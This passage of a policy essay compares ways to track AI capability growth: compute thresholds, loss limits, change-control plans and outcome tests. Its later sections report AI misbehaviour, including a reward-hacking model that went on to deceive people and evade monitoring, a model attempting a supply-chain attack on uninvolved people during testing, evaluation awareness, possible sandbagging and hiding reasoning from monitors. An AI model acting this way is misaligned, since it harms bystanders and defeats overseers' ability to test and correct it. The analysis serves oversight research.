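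The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. It describes the criterion as forward-looking, because companies may use more compute for modifications in future. But the criterion doesn't account for the possibility that small updates could become more effective without more compute.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April and July 2026, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold and mentions no change to the one-third rule, so those dates are probably mistakes. The fallback for models with systemic risk could still change. The Commission planned to review its compute thresholds this year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed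 to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Raising that threshold to 10²⁶ would also raise the fallback tenfold.

### Adding later training to the total

The guidelines also don't specify whether a modifier must add together the compute used in successive updates. Orrick advises companies to keep a running record, because the Commission emphasises responsibility over a model's whole life and counts compute cumulatively elsewhere.

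According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Cumulative counting prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting up its training, but small but effective updates barely change the total. The fine-tuning in *s1* added about 0.00013% to the compute behind its base model. If a developer repeated that run 10,000 times, each time with examples for a different skill, the total would rise by only 1.3%.

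The method can also produce false alarms. If a developer has used 9.9999 × 10²⁵ operations, a modest update to how the model writes letters could take it past the 10²⁶ threshold. The extra reporting would be tolerable for a large developer, but for a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, it matters whether the firm counts as having trained the whole model or only its own part. If the original model is already above the threshold, a single gradient step produces another model above it, even though the firm supplied almost none of the compute.

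SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune an already covered model. That is 30% of the bill's main compute threshold, close to the EU's fraction, but the amount was fixed regardless of the original model's compute. If the original model had used 10²⁷ operations, the bill would have applied to a modification using only 3% of that.

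### Multiples and months in company policies

Between 2023 and 2025, three leading AI developers used growth in effective compute to decide when to repeat their tests for dangerous abilities. This measure of inputs treats a better training method as additional computation. For example, if a new method gets the same result with half the operations, using it with the original number of operations doubles the effective compute.

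Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In December 2023, OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework that called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

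The multiples suited a series of ever larger training runs. They were much less useful for small updates, since a company would have to repeat the *s1* run more than 700,000 times to double the compute behind its model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead covered such updates with triggers based on elapsed time. A three-month trigger is crude, but it can catch improvements in memory and scaffolds as well as training, without anyone having to measure them. But if the accounting company added retries the day after a test, nobody would measure the effect for three months.

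The companies later relaxed or replaced these triggers. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold increase but changed three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped its numerical triggers and committed to regularly testing its most powerful models and any others that might show an exceptional increase in ability. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its twofold trigger with a broader rule covering new or updated deployments that had a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds.

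The newer wording can cover a small update with a large effect, which a threshold based on a multiple of compute would miss. But the rule requires a full test only if someone at the company suspects the effect. A fixed schedule protects better against surprises because it requires tests whether or not anyone suspects an effect. Anthropic's experience suggests that the schedule must leave enough time for worthwhile tests.

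### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way to handle products that change after approval. The maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will check each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for device software that uses AI in December 2024.

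A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how the maker will release the update.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays, and plans to retrain it twice a year on images from additional hospitals. Under its protocol, a new version must find at least 92% of the fractures in a separate set of test images, raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy bones, and do no worse than the current version for any age group. The company may release a version that finds 94% and passes the other checks, but if a version finds only 90%, hospitals keep the old one. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to return to the FDA, because that change was not in the plan.

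The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Endal and colleagues explain that a change to such a system is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The Act therefore distinguishes planned from unplanned changes without a compute threshold. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems, and Mayer Brown gives the new dates as December 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

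A change plan uses input limits to define which updates a reviewer has approved, a narrower purpose than restraining capability growth. The accounting company could specify its optimiser, learning rate, maximum number of steps and data sources, and the reviewer could approve monthly updates within those limits. Before releasing each version, the company would run the 200 ledgers and the other agreed tests to determine whether the update was good enough.

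This works best for a product with a narrow purpose. The fracture software has one task, so a set of X-rays can test most of what matters. A general assistant has far more abilities than its maker can list, so the plan would need broader safety tests. The reviewer would also have to decide how often unexpected results should require a new application.

A plan can still cover changes that a compute rule misses. If the accounting company had approval only for monthly fine-tuning, adding automatic retries in May would have required a new review, even though the change used no training compute.

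## Pretraining loss as a measure between inputs and abilities

A compute threshold does not account for better algorithms, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models made this weakness hard to ignore. Pretraining loss avoids this problem by measuring the resulting model.

### From probabilities to loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure the loss, an engineer runs the model on text it did not train on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. The engineer then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*:

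loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text begins "The client" and continues "paid the rent quarterly", with one token per word.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| paid | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| rent | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| quarterly | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The average loss is 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. If a better model gives "quarterly" a probability of 0.40, the average loss falls to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2.

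Lower loss also means better compression. With a suitable code, a token that the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one given a probability of one quarter takes two. At a loss of 0.91, a million tokens would take about 164 kilobytes, and at 0.76 about 137. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Predicting text well can require real ability. To predict the total at the bottom of a ledger, for example, a model has to do something like add up the entries.

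But the loss counts every token equally, however important it is. Suppose a ledger is 1,000 tokens long and its total is a single token. If a model raises the probability of the correct total from 0.01 to 0.90, it has more or less learned to add up that ledger, but its average loss on the text falls by only 0.0045 nats per token.

Raschka notes that pretraining loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though he finds that it tracks perceived performance remarkably well. In his account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. Engineers measure pretraining loss before the last two stages, so it reflects improvements to the pretraining algorithm but nothing the developer adds afterwards.

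### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed that AI developers use the measure to set common limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI had measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

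Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

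Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit. Many developers now monitor models with software that reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to that method. The proposal also addresses the problem of unforeseen abilities, because a developer can stop at a given loss without knowing which abilities would appear at a lower one.

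*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Comparing developers is difficult, a loss value doesn't correspond to a test result that anyone can act on, the measure leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would cover more than a third of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.60, but only a sixth if it were 0.40.

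Losses are hard to compare between developers partly because they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 1,000. If one tokenizer splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the losses are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Defenders of the proposal answered that it was not yet a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the developers would still need to use the same text.

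### Doubts about the shape of the curve

Cotra and colleagues report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the recent pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. How urgently developers need a limit therefore depends on whether the acceleration is real and will continue.

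Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That would distort comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but it wouldn't explain a bend in 2026.

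Another criticism is that OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites a post by Ord for this objection and tests it on open-weight models. He measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected his results. This makes the objection less likely to be right, but the evidence is indirect because he could not run OpenAI's models.

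gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the bend and offers an ordinary explanation for it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity that had been waiting for them. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, the recent pace should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. It would also mean that stored research can produce a sudden jump in ability, which matters for any limit that developers might later lift.

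### Kaplan's figures

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

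His main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which summarises a finished model's overall ability. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports the scores, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), by 极客慢生活, gives the loss values beside them. The public index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows nearly the same pattern.

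| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Their score difference is unlikely to be noise, since Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 144 to 149 for o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

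In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain also comes from inference, and pretraining loss measures neither contribution. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI found that letting a model reason first doesn't lower its perplexity.

The gap is even wider over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.2 scores 152. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time.

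These figures mostly cover a period when pretraining had stalled at OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and that GPT-6.2 is a huge leap from GPT-5.2. A loss limit would therefore restrict developers more in 2026 than in 2024, provided they don't respond by shifting their effort to post-training.

Kaplan expects they would, and thinks the result could be more dangerous. A flaw in how reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 connects this to Anthropic's November 2025 research, in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring in situations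 its training had not covered.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse by adjusting how they train, without making the model weaker. He would keep tracking loss but add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative metric. Kaplan's list answers part of that complaint, but someone would still have to choose the tests and the numbers, which a loss limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

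### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov's study of open models gives the only direct estimate of how much ability can grow while loss stays the same. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

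Ivanov concludes that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. Under a cap, developers would move people and computing power into later training, which could make progress faster than he estimates. But some open models have probably gained from distillation, which would help less if the cap applied to every developer.

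Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project are more pessimistic about how long the slowdown would last. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably help build smarter successors without breaking the perplexity limit.

### Gaming the number

Developers normally try to lower their models' loss, but a cap based on loss gives them a reason to raise it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss and perplexity are infinite on any text containing Z, however capable it is.

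A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token makes up 1% of the test text, and the model normally gives it a probability of one half where it occurs. If the developer trains the model to give it a probability of one in a million, the loss rises by about 0.13. That would cancel about ten months of improvement in loss at OpenAI's recent pace, though the model might lose only the ability to use that token.

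An auditor could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. In this example, a little training would teach the model to use the token again, which would bring the loss back down. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch flagrant cases, but they also describe honest changes that would be hard to classify. For instance, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps. Its models could then do worse at predicting the next token for reasons unrelated to the limit.

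Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could deliberately sabotage its score on a particular dataset, but he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

### Stored progress and shifting compute

A loss limit restricts which models a company can train, but it doesn't stop the company from researching better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months in earlier years. If that pace continued, after two years under a fixed limit a company could reach the same loss with an eighth of the compute. If the company then ignored the limit, or the industry raised it, the company could use all those improvements in its next training run. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up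 an overhang. They warn that someone could also steal or leak the unused methods, which would speed up developers who had never agreed to the limit.

They compare this with compute reallocation, in which companies move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. For example, a company that uses 60,000 chips for that research might move 40,000 to safety work. It could then run far fewer experiments, so it would probably discover fewer new methods and train fewer models.

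Compute reallocation also creates an overhang, because the company still has the chips. If it moved all 40,000 back, progress would speed up suddenly. But the company would need time to run the experiments it had put off, whereas under a loss limit it might already have the results. Stolen research notes would also be less valuable, since the company would have made fewer discoveries. Larsen and colleagues note a similar problem when a company delays releasing finished models, because it then has stronger systems than it is using.

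For these reasons, they rank a simple perplexity limit below other ways of slowing AI development, but still think adopting it would be better than doing nothing. In their view, an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. Developers might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. The proposal creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on all abilities, because later training can continue and use up part of the gain. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining algorithms. They would also want a neutral third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki doesn't name one.

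Larsen and colleagues disagree with Kaplan about the shift to reinforcement learning, though more about the likely effects than about the facts. They see a perplexity limit's omission of later training as a reason to add further limits. They accept that a perplexity limit might crowd out better measures, but expect the benefit of a first real standard to outweigh that harm. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward riskier training in the meantime. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how soon other limits would follow.

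Mowshowitz suggests a way to use loss without setting a limit on it. He wants every leading developer to publish its loss figures, even if outsiders can't compare them between companies at first, because the trend within one family of models is already informative. He considers loss a good candidate to be one of several measures, although he says it leaves out at least half the picture.

### Loss in a system that keeps adapting

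The accounting company's assistant changes only after pretraining, so fine-tuning, note-taking and retrying don't alter its base model's pretraining loss. The company could instead measure the loss of the current weights on the same text each month. This would detect some changes to the assistant, but the loss would not always fall when the assistant improved or rise when it got worse.

| Change to the assistant | Pretraining loss of its base model | Loss of its current weights on a fixed text |
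|---|---|---|
| A better base model | Falls | Usually falls |
| Fine-tuning on tax letters | Stays the same | Falls on similar text, may rise on other text |
| Reinforcement learning on ledgers | Stays the same | May fall, stay the same or rise |
| New notes in memory | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Retrying failed ledgers | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Reinforcement learning can raise the loss while the assistant improves, because the reward depends on the result, not on matching other people's wording. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to write "mismatch" or "discrepancy" when two totals differ, with a probability of 0.4 for each. Training rewards it for finding errors, and it gets better at finding them. The training also happens to strengthen "discrepancy", so the probability of "mismatch" falls to 0.05. Wherever the test text uses "mismatch", the loss on that word,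 which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, rises from 0.9 to 3.0.

Notes affect the loss only if the company includes them in the model's input during the measurement. With the note about card processors in its input, the assistant might predict a correct explanation of a $970 deposit much more accurately. The note would make almost no difference on general text, so the company would need test material about card payments. To choose that material, it would already have to know roughly what the assistant had learned.

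The company would benefit most from measuring loss when it replaces the base model, because a step limit that suited the old model may be too loose for a better one. The measurement needs no answer key and very little computing power. One H100 chip could run a million tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in less than three minutes. If the new model's loss on the company's accounting text were much lower than the old model's, the company could rerun the 200 ledgers and set a new step limit before it started training.

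A company can measure a model's loss on a test text if it has downloaded the weights. If it uses a model on a provider's servers, it needs the provider to return the probability of each token in the text, and some providers don't. Without those probabilities, the company could not use loss to detect that the provider had replaced the model with a stronger one.

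## Testing abilities directly, compared with capping inputs

If a provider replaces the accounting assistant's model without announcing it, the company can still test the assistant on the same 200 ledgers. An outcome test works through the same interface the accountants use, so it needs no access to weights, token probabilities or training logs.

An outcome test also measures capability growth itself, whatever its cause. The ledger score rises whether the assistant improved through fine-tuning, a merged model, a note about card processors or a second attempt at each ledger. The retries in May, which no cap covered, raised it from 90 to 150. The company can also use the test to clear a harmless change. If 1,500 training steps on letter style leave the score at 90, the company has evidence that its assistant got no better at ledgers.

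Test results are a more stable measure of capability over time than counts of training operations. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. A ten-hour horizon will mean much the same in 2027 as in 2026, while 10²⁶ FLOP produces a more capable model each year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A compute threshold could not have detected this speedup, because better research does not add to the count of operations.

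### A ban defined by ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would make an AI system's legality depend on its abilities. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that either "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

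A regulator applying the comparison with humans would first have to choose the domains and the people. A chatbot could outperform the average adult in law, medicine and physics years before it outperformed specialists. Suppose the regulator tests a system against experienced professionals in ten fields, and the system does clearly better in six, about as well in three and worse in one. The system meets the standard in nine fields if matching the professionals is enough, but in only six if it has to exceed them. The regulator would still have to decide whether six or nine out of ten is a "broad range".

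Published descriptions of the bill differ on whether superintelligence must exceed human ability or only match it. The summary uses the phrase "match or exceed", but the announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports a definition based on exceeding human ability. The difference could decide whether the ban covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals human reasoning without necessarily surpassing it. A regulator might have faced that question immediately. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg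 Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

The words "can easily be modified" would add a great deal of work. The regulator would have to test more than the released version, because a cheap update like the one in *s1* can greatly improve a model. It would have to fine-tune copies of the system, give them tools and repeated attempts, and test each one. It would also have to decide how much money or labour a modification can take and still count as easy. A rule defined by ability would therefore still need an input limit, on the testers' effort.

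Because it would be unsafe to let a system try to disempower humanity, a regulator would have to test component abilities, such as breaking into networks, deceiving officials and avoiding shutdown, and then judge whether together they were sufficient. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. These are easier to test but broadly worded. The accounting assistant, for example, writes notes that change how it later works, so on a broad reading it modifies its own functions.

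Errors in either direction would be serious, since the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. Besides using outcome tests, the bill would require developers to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which implies that a test might find one only after someone had built it. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

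### Late results and chosen tasks

A developer has to build a system before anyone can test it, and the system may do harm before the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test just before release comes too late to catch those risks when they emerge.

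Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software or services they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, setting up real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of the tests. If a law had required fresh results from those tests, none would have been available during the pause.

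Outside testers also depend on the developer's cooperation. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. METR had extensive access for its assessment of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Developers keep compute figures secret too, but an auditor who obtains one has less to interpret.

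Any test covers only selected tasks, and progress differs greatly between tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises results reported by MIT Technology Review, says that models kept improving rapidly on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. A regulator would therefore overestimate the growth in judgement by testing only programming, and could miss a large gain in hacking by testing only judgement.

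Companies' own safety policies share this weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their policies tended to focus on predefined categories such as biological weapons and hacking. Input caps have an advantage over direct tests here, at least for abilities that take a lot of input to acquire.

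### Tests that wear out

A test stops measuring growth once the system passes nearly all of it. The accounting assistant gets 150 of the 200 ledgers right, so it can still improve on 50. If it got 196 right, even a much better version could get only four more.

METR's tests have had the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous leading model had a horizon of about five hours, so the result was consistent with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold jump. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long people would take.

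METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on these tasks, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continues, models will reach 108 hours in just over seven months, and METR will need longer tasks again.

New tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million. Timing them on 50 tasks of 108 hours each would take 10,800 hours and, at the same hourly rate, cost more than $3 million. A large developer can afford that, but few regulators could afford it twice a year.

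Long tasks also make the absolute numbers less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. Stronger people may also have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and this has not been tested. Still, these results suggest that a rule should use time horizons to detect rapid growth, for which they are fairly reliable, and avoid making a system illegal at exactly 10 hours.

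### Effort and concealment

A system that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too if the testers did not find out how to bring it out. The accounting assistant, for example, solves 45% of the test ledgers without retries and 75% with them. A rule has to specify the tools, the number of attempts, the computation per task and any fine-tuning, or two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

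Under a ceiling, a developer that tests its own models has an incentive to put little effort into elicitation, because a low score lets it continue. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of effort or by paying independent testers for each ability they demonstrate.

The model might also conceal what it can do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Anthropic measured more narrowly whether recognising a test shaped a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.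 cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

Both figures come from tests of behaviour, and a model that suspects it is being tested has a more obvious reason to behave well than to get a calculation wrong. The evidence that models recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that recognition lowers their ability scores. But if a law required the government to destroy any system with a high score, a system trying to avoid destruction would have a reason to fail.

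Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In replications of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as evidence of a real failure even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

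Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's written reasoning. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, according to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating. But this method works only while models write down the reasoning that matters. UK AISI found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

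### When a gain disappears in the noise

Small gains are hard to detect even if the model does its best and the testers ask the right questions. Suppose the accounting company has a large pool of questions, about half of which the assistant answers correctly. It gives the March version 1,000 questions at random and the April version another 1,000, and the score rises from 50% to 52%. Some of that difference could be luck, because one sample may contain easier questions. The standard error is the typical size of such random variation:

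standard error of one score = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 2.2 points. If the assistant had not changed, the scores would differ by no more than 4.4 points in 95% of such comparisons. The two-point gain is well within that range. A comparison of this size would detect a real two-point gain only about one time in seven.

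To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, the company would need:

questions per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 limits the rate of false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The 200 ledgers are far too few for this. With a score near 50%, the results from two separate sets of 200 would have to differ by about 20 ledgers before the company could rule out luck with 95% confidence. The jump of 60 in May was well above that threshold, but the company could easily miss a monthly gain of four.

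Monthly gains of two points add up to 24 points in a year. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, it could dismiss every gain as noise. It would do better to compare each new version with the last one that passed a full review. After four months the accumulated gain would be eight points, and a test with 1,000 questions per version would have about a 95% chance of detecting it. The reference version must stay fixed until the next full review, because otherwise later comparisons would leave out the earlier gains.

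The company can also reduce the noise by giving both versions the same questions. Most answers will not change, and the questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, no longer add random variation to the difference. Suppose the new version gains 6% of the questions and loses 4%, for a net gain of two points:

standard error of the difference = √((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.0 percentage point

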